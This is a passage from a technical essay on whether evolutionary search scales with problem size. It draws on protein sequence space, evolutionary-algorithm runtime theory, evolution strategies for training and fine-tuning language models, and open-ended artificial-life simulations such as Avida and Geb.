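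At the other extreme, Dryden, Thomson and White (2008) argued in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life* that the exact amino acid matters so little at most positions that the space is effectively tiny. If only two classes of amino acid mattered, a chain of 100 would have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, meaningfully different versions. They estimated that life has tried between 4 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10⁴³ sequences, and concluded that it may have explored all the useful ones. That conclusion is hard to accept because the upper limit assumes that every bacterial gene on Earth turns into an entirely new one every year. Their case for treating many sequences as equivalent is much better supported.

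Miller's earlier paper, *A percolation theory analysis of continuous functional paths in protein sequence space* (2024), used simulations to confirm that long paths become common when the share of working sequences exceeds roughly 1/N, which is Maynard Smith's condition in another form. For Axe's enzyme to meet this condition, working sequences would have to be about 10⁷⁴ times as dense near other working sequences as they are overall. Clustering routinely produces enormous ratios. Twelve-letter English words have about 10 billion times as many neighbours as they would if scattered randomly, even though English is a poorly connected space. Miller accepts that some regions of protein space are clustered enough for extensive paths, and attributes this to proteins being highly optimised. He and Maynard Smith therefore agree on what a connected network requires, and the tolerance measurements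 indicate that working proteins usually meet that requirement locally.

### From one kind of protein to another

It is harder to tell whether networks extend from one kind of protein to a very different one. *Percolation in protein sequence space* (Buchholz, Fademrecht and Pleiss, 2017) grouped the known members of six large protein families by similarity and found the distribution of group sizes that a connected network would produce. This evidence is indirect, and Miller objects that the paper did not account for the threshold.

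*High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* (Kantroo, Wagner and Machta, 2024) applied Maynard Smith's game to real proteins. In place of a dictionary, it used ESM2, an AI model trained on protein sequences, to score how plausible each intermediate was. Two enzymes from the beta-lactamase family differed at 163 positions, and all ten computed paths between them stayed within the range of the two enzymes' scores. Changing the differing positions in random order produced intermediates that scored much worse. Between two enzymes that fold into different shapes, even the best path crossed a short stretch of implausible sequences.

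The model only predicts fitness, and Kantroo and colleagues think some of the proteins along their paths are probably not viable. The gap between the two folds could be real, or it could come from a flaw in the search or the model. Evolution can also do more than change one amino acid at a time. It can duplicate a gene and let one copy change while the other keeps working, or join pieces of existing proteins. Reusing pieces of working proteins is safer than using random ones. Beta-lactamase kept working 79% of the time after a substitution taken from a working relative, compared with 54% after a random substitution.

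### Joining trained neural networks

Large neural networks can also have connecting paths. If two copies of a network start from different random weights and learn the same task, both end up accurate but with quite different weights. A network with weights halfway between theirs usually performs badly. In 2018 Timur Garipov and colleagues, and independently Felix Draxler and colleagues, showed that curved paths can avoid this region of high error. They used gradient descent to adjust the path until the networks all along it were nearly as accurate as those at the ends.

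One explanation is spare capacity. Suppose a network has a single layer of 100 hidden units, which do the calculations between its input and its output. Solution A uses only the first 50 and solution B only the last 50. In A, the last 50 units have output weights of zero, so we can give them B's input weights without affecting the predictions. We then gradually turn down A's output weights while turning up B's. The network's prediction is always a weighted average of the two solutions' predictions, and its squared error is never more than the same weighted average of their errors. If both solutions use the same 50 units, we can first copy A's working units into the idle half and gradually shift the output weights to the copy. This frees the original units to take on B's weights, much as duplicating a gene frees the original to change.

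This manoeuvre requires spare units, which is why size helps. But the finding is weaker support for evolutionary search than it may appear, because the paths join networks that are already good and the researchers found them with gradients. A blind search would still have to get from a bad network to a good one.

### When size helps

Each additional part gives a design more one-step variants, so a smaller fraction of them needs to work. Size therefore helps when f, the fraction that does work, falls more slowly than 1/N, and hurts when it falls faster. How f changes with size depends mainly on how many other parts each part has to be compatible with.

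Suppose every part has ten possible alternatives, and each alternative has a 90% chance of being compatible with any given part it interacts with. The table shows the average number of working neighbours in two cases.

| Parts in the design | Every part interacts with all the others | Every part interacts with five others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 59 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 295 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 590 |

In the fully entangled design, the network splits into disconnected pieces somewhere between 50 and 100 parts, even with a generous 90% chance of compatibility. In the other, a larger design has more paths. The ladders in English break down for a related reason. Whether a letter fits depends on all the other letters in the word, and only exact spellings count. English has roughly as many twelve-letter words as five-letter ones, although there are 8 billion times as many twelve-letter strings. The number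 of working proteins or programs, by contrast, can multiply with length, because many of the added parts can vary without disrupting the others.

How a design is encoded also matters. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* compares ten sets of rules for how the letters of RNA, a relative of DNA, pair up. The pairing determines the molecule's shape. In the study's simulations, populations reached the fittest shape more than 80% of the time on average under the best three sets, which include the natural one, and less than 70% of the time under the worst four. People who design a program search choose its encoding, so they have some control over whether paths survive as programs grow.

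In real software, 36.8% of random edits left programs still passing their tests. That is far above the threshold, since a program of even a few hundred lines has thousands of possible edits. But an evolved program may be more entangled than code that people wrote. It may also have a high f for an unhelpful reason, as in Langdon's deep programs, where most mutations have no visible effect. Such a program has many paths open to it, but selection cannot favor one over another.

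## How fast does the cost of search grow with problem size?

The computation that evolutionary search needs grows slowly with problem size if single changes keep raising the score, and exponentially if many parts must be right at once before the score improves. Theorists can prove which kind of growth occurs on simple problems, but testing small versions of a problem often can't show which kind it has. On neural networks with billions of weights, evolutionary methods have worked far better than the standard theory suggests, though nearly always on networks that gradient descent had already trained.

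### One parent and one child

The simplest evolutionary algorithm that theorists study keeps one string of n bits, called the parent. In each trial it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) gives pseudocode for a version with a larger population and the same mutation rule. The cost of a search is the number of copies it has to score.

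A copy has one flipped bit on average, but about 37% of copies (1/e, where e is about 2.718) have none, so those trials are wasted. The chance that a copy differs from its parent in one particular bit and nowhere else is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 1/(en). The algorithm therefore makes single improvements about e times more slowly than the one-flip search in the earlier examples. But it sometimes flips several bits at once, which lets it escape from a local optimum.

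On OneMax, the score is the number of ones in a string of n bits. When k zeros remain, flipping any one of them alone improves the score, so the average wait for an improvement is at most about en/k trials. Adding the waits from k = n down to k = 1 gives a total of at most about en(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) trials, which is about e n ln n for long strings.

In the leading-ones problem, only the ones before the first zero count, so 11101111 scores 3. To improve, the search must flip the first zero and leave all the ones before it unchanged. The average number of trials per improvement rises from n at the start to en at the end, with a mean of (e − 1)n, or about 1.72n. The bits after the first zero don't affect the score and stay random, so about half of them are already ones when the search reaches them. The search therefore needs only about n/2 improvements, which take about 0.86n² trials in total.

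The leading ones landscape has a single peak and no traps. According to *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (2016), Rudolph designed it to disprove Mühlenbein's conjecture that the running time is of order n log n on every landscape with one peak. Tuning the algorithm helps little. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a best mutation rate of about 1.59/n, which lowers the running time only to 0.77n².

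A third problem has a gap just below the peak. The score rises with the number of ones until three zeros remain, but strings with one or two zeros score lower than all other strings. The search easily reaches the edge of the gap, but then it has to flip the last three zeros in a single trial, which has a probability of about 1/(en³). One-flip search would never cross the gap. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), which uses language models to prove results of this kind in a proof checker, gives the general rule that crossing a gap of k bits takes on the order of nᵏ trials.

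If only one string scores above zero, the search wanders at random until it hits that string. According to *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023), Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer worked out the precise runtime in 1999. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) gives their result as 2ⁿ/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58 × 2ⁿ. The factor of 1.58 comes from wasted trials in which no bit flips.

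The table shows what these formulas imply for three lengths of string.

| Length of string | Every one counts (e n ln n) | Leading ones (0.86n²) | Gap of three bits (en³) | Single rewarded string (1.58 × 2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 63 | 86 | 2,700 | 1,600 |
| 100 bits | 1,300 | 8,600 | 2.7 million | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 bits | 19,000 | 860,000 | 2.7 billion | 1.7 × 10³⁰¹ |

At ten bits, finding the single rewarded string takes less search than crossing the gap. At 100 bits, a computer can cross the gap in seconds but has no chance of finding the string. An engineer who tested both problems only at ten bits would wrongly expect the string to be easier at 100 bits too. The scaling objection is strongest here, because success at ten bits is compatible with any of the four columns.

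In this case, testing at a second size would reveal the difference. At 20 bits, crossing the gap takes about 22,000 trials, while finding the single string takes about 1.7 million. But a trend measured over small sizes can mislead if the obstacles grow with problem size. Suppose the gap is always a tenth as wide as the string is long. At 20 bits, the search has to flip two bits at once, which takes about 1,100 trials. At 100 bits, it has to flip ten at once, which takes about 10²⁰. AutoML-Zero's measured curve could mislead in the same way, since nobody knows whether longer programs contain wider gaps.

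Evolutionary search can also do far worse than random search. In the earlier toy problem that leads the search to 00000000, flipping all eight bits at once takes about 8⁸ (17 million) trials on average, whereas random search needs 256. The average can't exceed nⁿ trials for a string of n bits, because each trial has at least an n⁻ⁿ chance of turning any string into any other.

### The Royal Road

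Many users of genetic algorithms expected crossover to make large problems manageable, because it can join partial solutions from two parents. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) called it a "folk theorem", without firm theoretical grounding, that genetic algorithms would therefore beat hill climbing on many hard problems. They designed a family of landscapes, called Royal Roads, to which crossover should have been well suited.

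The simplest Royal Road divides a string of 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. A block adds 8 to the score only when all its bits are ones. Crossover could combine a parent that has finished the first block with one that has finished the fifth. A hill climber that changes one bit at a time gets no guidance within an unfinished block, so the researchers expected it to struggle.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest reported that one hill climber beat a genetic algorithm. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the best string, while a hill climber that flipped one random bit at a time needed 6,179. Two other hill climbers never found it within 256,000 evaluations. The successful one accepted changes that left the score the same, so it could drift across the flat stretches between finishing one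 block of the string and the next.

The genetic algorithm was slow largely because of hitchhiking. When a string completed a block, its copies soon filled the population, and they carried along whatever zeros the string had elsewhere. The other strings disappeared, along with any progress on other blocks, before crossover could use them.

The hill climber needs about 301 trials to complete its first block of eight bits. Later blocks take longer because more flips are wasted on blocks that are already finished. For N blocks, the calculated total is 301 × N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) trials. This gives about 6,500 for eight blocks, close to the measured average.

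The size of the blocks matters much more than their number. A 128-bit string would take about 16,000 trials to find if it were made of sixteen eight-bit blocks, but about 1.4 million if it were made of eight sixteen-bit blocks, because each bit added to a block doubles the number of trials needed to find that block. Whether a search scales therefore depends less on the total size of the problem than on how much has to be in place before the score first improves.

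Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that recognises each finished block immediately, stores it and splices it together with the others. It would need only about 700 trials on the eight-block problem. It can't be used in practice because it has to know in advance which blocks matter, but it shows how much crossover could contribute if hitchhiking didn't interfere.

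They then made a real genetic algorithm more like the ideal one, with a population of 500 and weaker selection, and tested it on a harder landscape. The fitness of a 128-bit string now rose slightly for its first complete block, and again for an adjacent pair, a group of four and a group of eight. The genetic algorithm completed groups of four about twice as often as the hill climber, and sooner. An extra block didn't raise fitness until it completed a pair, so a hill climber could lose it through mutations that left fitness unchanged. Neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations. Crossover can therefore help, but it doesn't answer the scaling objection in general.

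### Ample time or exponential time?

Biologists and mathematicians have disagreed about similar calculations for living things. In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) answered the objection that evolution would need an exponential number of mutations. They concluded that there has been "ample time" if the calculation accounts for natural selection in a reasonable way.

"There's Plenty of Time for Evolution" models a genome as a word that has to match a target. In every round, all the wrong letters change at random, and selection keeps each one that becomes correct. With an alphabet of K letters and a word of L letters, the number of rounds grows roughly as K ln L, whereas random search would need Kᴸ attempts. A word of 1,000 letters from an alphabet of 20 would take about 150 rounds. The calculation is correct, but the model assumes that every correct letter is useful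 regardless of the other letters. It is a version of OneMax in which many letters can improve in the same round.

Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic result in 2014. They found that evolution takes exponential time on many landscapes, even when there are many targets and selection guides the population over a broad region around each target. When sequences are long, nearly all starting points lie outside these regions. Suppose selection starts to help when half the letters of a DNA sequence are correct. Because DNA has four letters, a random sequence has about a quarter of them correct. The chance that at least half are correct is about 1 in 15 million for 100 letters, and about 1 in 10⁶⁴ for 1,000.

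Chatterjee and colleagues also proposed that a search can avoid this problem if a process such as gene duplication keeps producing fresh copies of a sequence only a few steps from the target. After each failure, the search can start again from one of these copies. The search time is then polynomial, meaning it grows as a fixed power of the sequence's length, as it does for a gap of fixed width. This seems a more realistic picture of how organisms acquire new genes than a search from a random sequence.

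Artem Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that even guidance at every step doesn't guarantee a fast search. On some landscapes with a single peak, each uphill step changes only one letter, but the path winds so much that its length grows exponentially with the number of letters. He also argued that when each gene's effect can depend on two others, some landscapes are so hard that no evolutionary process can find even a local optimum in polynomial time, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

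These results are consistent because they describe different landscapes. Wilf and Ewens assume that rewards are independent and available from the start. In Chatterjee's slow cases, the rewards begin too close to the target, and in Kaznatcheev's, they lead upwards by a very long route. Kaznatcheev's proofs concern the worst possible landscapes and don't establish that organisms or programs commonly face them. A population on one of his landscapes keeps getting fitter even if it never reaches a peak, and that improvement may be enough for an engineer.

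### Valiant's definition of evolvability

In work published in full in 2009, the Harvard computer scientist Leslie Valiant used the growth in search cost to define which kinds of behaviour Darwinian evolution could acquire with realistic resources. In his model, an organism receives n yes-or-no inputs and responds to them, and an ideal function gives the best response in every situation. Fitness is how well the organism's responses agree with the ideal ones, averaged over the situations it meets.

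In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and each has a limited number of experiences. Selection picks a mutant that did noticeably better, or a neutral one if none did. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if some mutation scheme can reach any desired accuracy on every function in the class. The number of generations, mutants and experiences needed must grow only polynomially with n and with the accuracy required, so success at one value of n does not show that a class is evolvable.

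Valiant proved that some simple rules, such as "respond only if inputs 2, 5 and 9 are all on", are evolvable when the inputs are random. Parity rules are not evolvable, because the ideal response depends on whether an odd number of inputs in some hidden set are on. An organism that has the set wrong by one input agrees with the ideal response exactly half the time, the same as an organism that has it completely wrong. Only the exact set does better than chance, so evolving parity is like searching for a single rewarded string.

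Ordinary algebra can quickly find parity's hidden set from a list of examples, because each example gives an equation. Evolution gets stuck because selection depends only on an average score. Vitaly Feldman made this precise by proving that the evolvable functions are those a learner can find using only measurements of how strongly its guesses correlate with the right answers. So evolution cannot scale to some simple tasks, whatever the mutation scheme. Whether the abilities of a complex AI resemble parity or the easier rules is an open question that Valiant's theory doesn't settle.

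### Guessing directions

Neural networks allow a different test, because evolutionary search can be compared with gradient descent. Gradient descent calculates the slope with respect to each of a network's d weights. A search that uses only scores can estimate the slope in one random direction by comparing the scores on either side. On average, the square of that slope is only 1/d of the square of the steepest slope.

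Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) proved in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that a search using pairs of scores needs about d times as many steps as gradient descent to reach the same error on convex problems, which have a single valley. Here d is the number of parameters. After k steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k for gradient descent and √d/√k for the search using scores. No other way of using the scores can do much better in the worst case. For a language model with seven billion weights, the theory allows a slowdown by a factor of seven billion.

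Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, found nothing like that. They fine-tuned existing language models (adapted them to particular tasks) by testing one random direction at a time. For a model with 350 million weights, they used 100,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary fine-tuning, and came within five percentage points of its results when they had enough examples. For a model with 13 billion weights, they used 20,000 steps, compared with 625, and did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better on 7 of 11 tasks. The method needed about a twelfth of the memory because it doesn't have to store the intermediate results that gradient calculations require.

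Malladi and colleagues explain this by arguing that moving the network in most directions hardly changes its error. A random step moves the network mainly in directions unrelated to the task. If the error rises steeply in all of them, the steps must be tiny, and progress slows by a factor of d. If it rises in only a few, the irrelevant movement is harmless and the steps can be larger. They prove that the slowdown then depends not on d but on r, a measure of how many directions the error curves appreciably in. They could not measure r for a large model, so the explanation is plausible but not established. The proof also assumes that the network has already trained for many steps on a similar objective, and in practice the method worked only with prompts that made the new task resemble the model's original training.

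### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies extend this idea to a population. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. Each iteration makes 30 copies of a model, adds different random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies. It then changes the original model's weights by a weighted average of the 30 noise patterns, in which patterns with above-average scores count positively and those with below-average scores count negatively.

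Qiu and colleagues tested the method mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning that use gradients to make rewarded answers more likely. Each method could evaluate the same number of puzzles.

| Model and number of weights | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
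|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The comparison was fair to reinforcement learning, because the researchers tuned its settings for each model but used a single set for evolution. However, it tested gradient methods where they are weakest. In Countdown, a model is told only whether its whole answer was right, so reinforcement learning, like evolution, has to estimate from noisy rewards which changes would help. By contrast, during a language model's original training, every word of text provides a correct answer and an accurate gradient.

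Why a population of 30 can work in a space of billions of dimensions still needs explaining. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) report in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that in several training runs, all the noisy copies scored worse than the original in iteration after iteration, yet the original kept improving. One of these runs trained a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 iterations and tested 15,000 copies in total, or one for every 470,000 weights.

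Suppose you are standing in fog a little below the top of a hill, and you send out 30 scouts, each of whom walks the same long distance in a random direction. They may all overshoot and end up lower than you. But those who started towards the top will have dropped less, so you can still use their relative heights to choose the direction of a short step. The comparison is fair because random noise patterns in a very high-dimensional space all have almost exactly the same length. Smaller steps would produce some better copies, but Dailey and colleagues found that training then went more slowly, because random irregularities in the scores obscured the differences.

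Averaging over N copies keeps the useful part of the update the same size and shrinks the irrelevant part in proportion to 1/√N. The irrelevant part is still much larger. With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the model moves about √(7,000,000,000/30), or 15,000, units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. Yet the improvement per step stopped growing at a population of about 30, which implies that the irrelevant movement was no longer limiting the improvement much and fits Malladi's explanation well.

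*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that searching all the weights directly is "ineffective and unstable" at this scale because random directions are almost at right angles to the useful one. The geometry is right, and Dailey's factor of 15,000 expresses the same fact, but the conclusion follows only if moving at right angles to the useful direction does damage. *Hyper-ES* instead searches a small space built from directions that already reduce the error, which gives evolution still more help.

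The required population also depends on the model and how it is scored. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with half a billion weights got worse late in training with populations of 8 or 16 but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models three and six times as large did about equally well with 16, 32 or 64. Larger networks can therefore be easier to search than smaller ones if they have already been trained, although the factor of d would suggest the opposite. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that coarse rewards require larger populations, because when answers are marked only right or wrong, the scores from a small population often carry no usable signal.

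### How dense good solutions are after training

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, appears to make the search easy. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to pretrained Qwen models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights and counted how often a noisy copy did better on a task than the original. The share of copies that improved rose steadily with model size. Improved copies were rare around small models, which they call a needle-in-a-haystack regime, but formed a thicket around large ones. Most of the copies in the thicket were better at some tasks and worse at others.

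When good solutions are that common, even random search works. Gan and Isola typically tried several thousand random changes, kept the 50 best copies and chose each answer by a vote among them. With equal computation for training, this mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, though voting takes 50 times as much computation per answer. Evolution had likewise done no better than random search on Stimpson's easiest sorting tasks, where working programs were plentiful.

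Some of the improvement was superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with three billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points by putting answers it had already worked out into the required format, and 12.3 points by solving problems it had previously got wrong. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the test with 18 models, drawing 300 noisy copies of each at every noise level. On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the copies that the researchers scored a second time counted as experts, so the effect is not limited to one family of models.

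Random guessing around untrained weights scored close to zero at every model size. It also did not improve GPT-2, a small early language model with 0.1 billion weights. In a miniature version of the experiment, where a network learned to continue simple curves, random changes produced useful variety only after training on several kinds of curve. Almost none of the changes affected an untrained network. Gan and Isola conclude that finding good weights in the first place may still require a structured method such as gradient descent. The gains from random guessing also levelled off with larger models and more guesses, so the thicket may not extend to abilities far beyond those the model already has.

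### Training a language model from scratch

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) tested evolution without a pretrained model. Their method, EGGROLL, makes very large populations practical. Most of a network's weights are stored in large grids, and ordinary evolution strategies need a separate grid of noise for every copy of the network. EGGROLL builds each noise grid by multiplying two short lists of numbers together. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it stores 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The researchers report that models with a billion weights train a hundred times as fast.

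Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, for grids of this width, the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the random variation in each update. They also improved the method and tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights.

Sarkar and colleagues used populations of up to 1,048,576 to train a small language model from random weights. The model worked entirely with whole numbers, which makes gradients hard to use. The best version needed 3.40 bits to encode each character-sized unit of text (lower is better). A Transformer, the standard design for language models, needed 3.58 bits after plain gradient descent with the same number of layers, the same width and the same amount of text per step. The evolved model did slightly better, but both were very weak compared with large language models, which need less than one bit.

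The evolved model also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, which is a large increase for so small a network but far below a factor of d. A population of two, roughly what Malladi and colleagues had used for fine-tuning, did much worse than the large populations. Fine-tuning took far less computation. In 12 hours on 32 GPUs, it raised the score of a pretrained model with 14 billion weights from 13% to 30% on a difficult mathematics competition.

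EGGROLL is strong evidence that blind variation can train a network from nothing, but weaker evidence for Le's hope of evolving complex programs. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, with small enough noise, the average update in a very large network approaches the gradient. Evolution strategies then use a lot of computation to estimate that gradient, which exists because a small change in a weight usually has a small effect. This is not guaranteed for a small change in a program's text. We also cannot tell from one small model how the factor of 180 would change as networks grow.

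## Does simulated evolution keep producing new complexity?

Simulated evolution has produced abilities that its first organisms lacked, including some that require dozens of instructions working together. But most simulations eventually stop producing anything fundamentally new, and in the best-documented exception, complexity grows only with the logarithm of the simulation's size. Holloway's claim that algorithms cannot generate endless novelty goes well beyond the theorem he cites for it. A useful AI would not need endless novelty, so the plateaus matter only if simulations reach them before producing such an AI.

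### Logic functions in Avida

Avida is a simulation in which short computer programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for running time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to follow, step by step, the evolution of a difficult function called EQU. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions, NAND, performs logic. It outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Computing EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to read, move and output the numbers. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

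Each population started with 3,600 identical organisms that could copy themselves but perform no logic. An organism that evolved EQU received 32 times as much running time. Eight simpler logic functions also increased running time, from 2 times for those that need one NAND to 16 times for those that need four. Under these rules, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only EQU earned extra running time, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations tested more genomes on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million).

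In the most closely studied lineage, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The complete record of the organism's ancestry shows that the function evolved gradually, although advocates of intelligent design have cited this kind of dependence as a sign that a system could not have done so. Of the 35, 22 also served simpler functions, so evolution had mostly reused parts that were already being rewarded.

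Some steps along the way also reduced fitness. One mutation in this lineage disabled NAND and cut fitness by more than half, and the next one produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation in this way, so a population can sometimes pass through a brief drop in fitness to reach a higher level.

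Lenski and colleagues supplied the stepping stones, and they anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck". They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. This is a good answer for biology, but an engineer still has to know what to reward. The experiment suggests that the engineer needs to know less than Toffoli's camera example implies. The researchers rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs except a trivial one, without working out a route to EQU. When they withheld the reward for one or two simpler functions at a time, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%, compared with 46% before), so no single stepping stone was essential. However, EQU is a tiny task, and nobody has a comparable list of rewards for the abilities between an empty program and a general AI.

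### Where simulations stall

Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software, chemistry or hardware, want evolution to continue without a target. In *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), Taylor, Bedau and colleagues loosely define an open-ended system as one that can keep producing novel organisms instead of settling into a nearly stable state. Some definitions also require growing complexity.

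Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is the classic example of a system that stops producing new adaptations. Its self-copying programs evolved without an explicit fitness function, and parasites appeared that used their neighbours' copying code. Yet every run eventually reached a point where all new variants were neutral.

One explanation is that such worlds offer too little to adapt to. The physicist Steen Rasmussen found that his simulated protocells, very simple self-copying chemical systems, could evolve only a faster metabolism. A richer environment gave them more scope to evolve, but he warned that adding complexity without a principle tends to produce "black tar". Another explanation is that a finite world has room for only a few of biology's great transitions in succession. In these transitions, such as the one from single cells to many-celled bodies, individuals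 merge into larger individuals. Some simulations have produced such a transition, but each one leaves a smaller population of larger organisms.

The plateaus may also reflect a lack of computing power. Taylor and colleagues report that some researchers would assume a system is unbounded until someone finds what limits it, while others think existing systems lack an essential ingredient. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites early evidence that computing resources are at least part of the limit. The strongest evidence comes from a system called Geb.

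### Measuring open-endedness

A useful test has to exclude trivial novelty. If longer bit strings always beat shorter ones, evolution will produce new adaptations forever without doing anything interesting. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard therefore measured whether innovations both keep arriving and keep proving useful. They treated an evolving system as a collection of components, such as genes, and gave each a count of the time steps in which it had been in use:

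aᵢ(t) = number of steps up to t in which component i was in use, or 0 if it is absent at t

Adding these counts gives the system's total activity. If three genes have been in use for 100, 40 and 5 steps, total activity is 145, and it drops to 45 if the oldest gene dies out. A second statistic measures activity among components that have only recently lasted long enough to count as adaptive. The researchers set that threshold by running a "shadow" copy of the system in which survival is random. Evolution counts as unbounded if total activity keeps growing and new components keep becoming established. Bedau and Packard found this pattern in the fossil record but in none of the artificial systems they tested.

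Geb was the first artificial system to pass the test. It is a grid of 400 squares in which agents move, fight and reproduce, each controlled by a small neural network that grows from its genes. Nothing scores the agents, so selection comes entirely from their interactions. After Geb passed, its creator looked for faults in the test (Channon, 2006, *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*). The shadow population drifts away from the real one over time, which makes it a poor comparison, and one gene that survives forever can raise the average indefinitely. Channon therefore reset the shadow at regular intervals and used the median instead of the average. Geb still passed in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, the population effectively died out or the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

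Channon could recognise behaviours such as following, fleeing and mimicry in the system that passed the test, but its later networks became too complicated to interpret. The test statistic also rises when genes persist, which is different from organisms becoming more complex.

Channon (2019), in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, then measured complexity directly, by counting the different genes that help build an agent's network. He varied the width of the world from 10 to 80 squares and the maximum network size from 20 to 160 neurons. Raising only one of these limits eventually stopped increasing complexity. When he raised both together, complexity kept increasing up to the largest limits he could test. The experiments took years of computing time.

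This is the best evidence that a plateau can result from a shortage of room, but it also supports the scaling objection. Complexity grew logarithmically, so each doubling of both limits added about the same amount of complexity. Ten such increases would take a thousand times as many neurons per agent and, because the world is two-dimensional, a million times as many agents. Channon concludes that complexity comparable to nature's will almost certainly require faster than logarithmic growth, and that nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

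Researchers still disagree about what to measure. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) describes unresolved ambiguities in both the definition and the measurement of open-endedness.

### What Holloway and Marks proved

In 2018 Holloway and Robert Marks proved that no algorithm can detect unlimited novelty. Their proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of the information in a string. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) informally defines the complexity K(x) of a string x as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the flips.

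You can prove that a string is simple by producing a short program that outputs it, but to prove that it is complex, you have to show that no short program does. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin discovered a limit on such proofs. *Extending Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) states that for any sufficiently powerful formal theory that proves only true statements, there is a constant c such that the theory cannot prove K(x) > c for any string x, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

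To see why, suppose a theory could prove that some string has a complexity above a million bits. We could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one like this, then prints the string. If the part that checks proofs takes 10,000 bits, the program needs only about 20 more to specify the number one million. A program of about 10,020 bits would then print a string that no program under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the theory contains no such proof.

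The same reasoning applies to evolution if we write the history of a population as a string. If new organisms keep adding information that the earlier ones lacked, the complexity of that string grows without bound. No algorithm can reliably confirm this growth, because it would have to certify complexities above Chaitin's ceiling.

The theorem is about recognising novelty, but in 2020 Holloway told Mind Matters that he and Marks had proved it "impossible to generate endless novelty through algorithmic techniques". A program that counts refutes this if novelty is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The program prints every string of one bit, then every string of two bits, and so on. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string of every length cannot be produced by a program shorter than itself. We can therefore prove that the counting program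 prints strings of unlimited complexity, although Chaitin's theorem prevents us from proving which of the longer strings they are.

Most of those strings are useless noise, so Holloway could reply that he meant meaningful novelty. He had made a more careful argument in a fable, Mind Matters' *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?* (2018). An inventor offers a king a machine whose shortest possible recipe has 100 lines. If the machine produced 1,000 inventions, each with at least one line that none of the others could supply, the shortest recipe for the whole set would need at least 1,000 lines. But the machine's 100 lines already produce the set, which is a contradiction.

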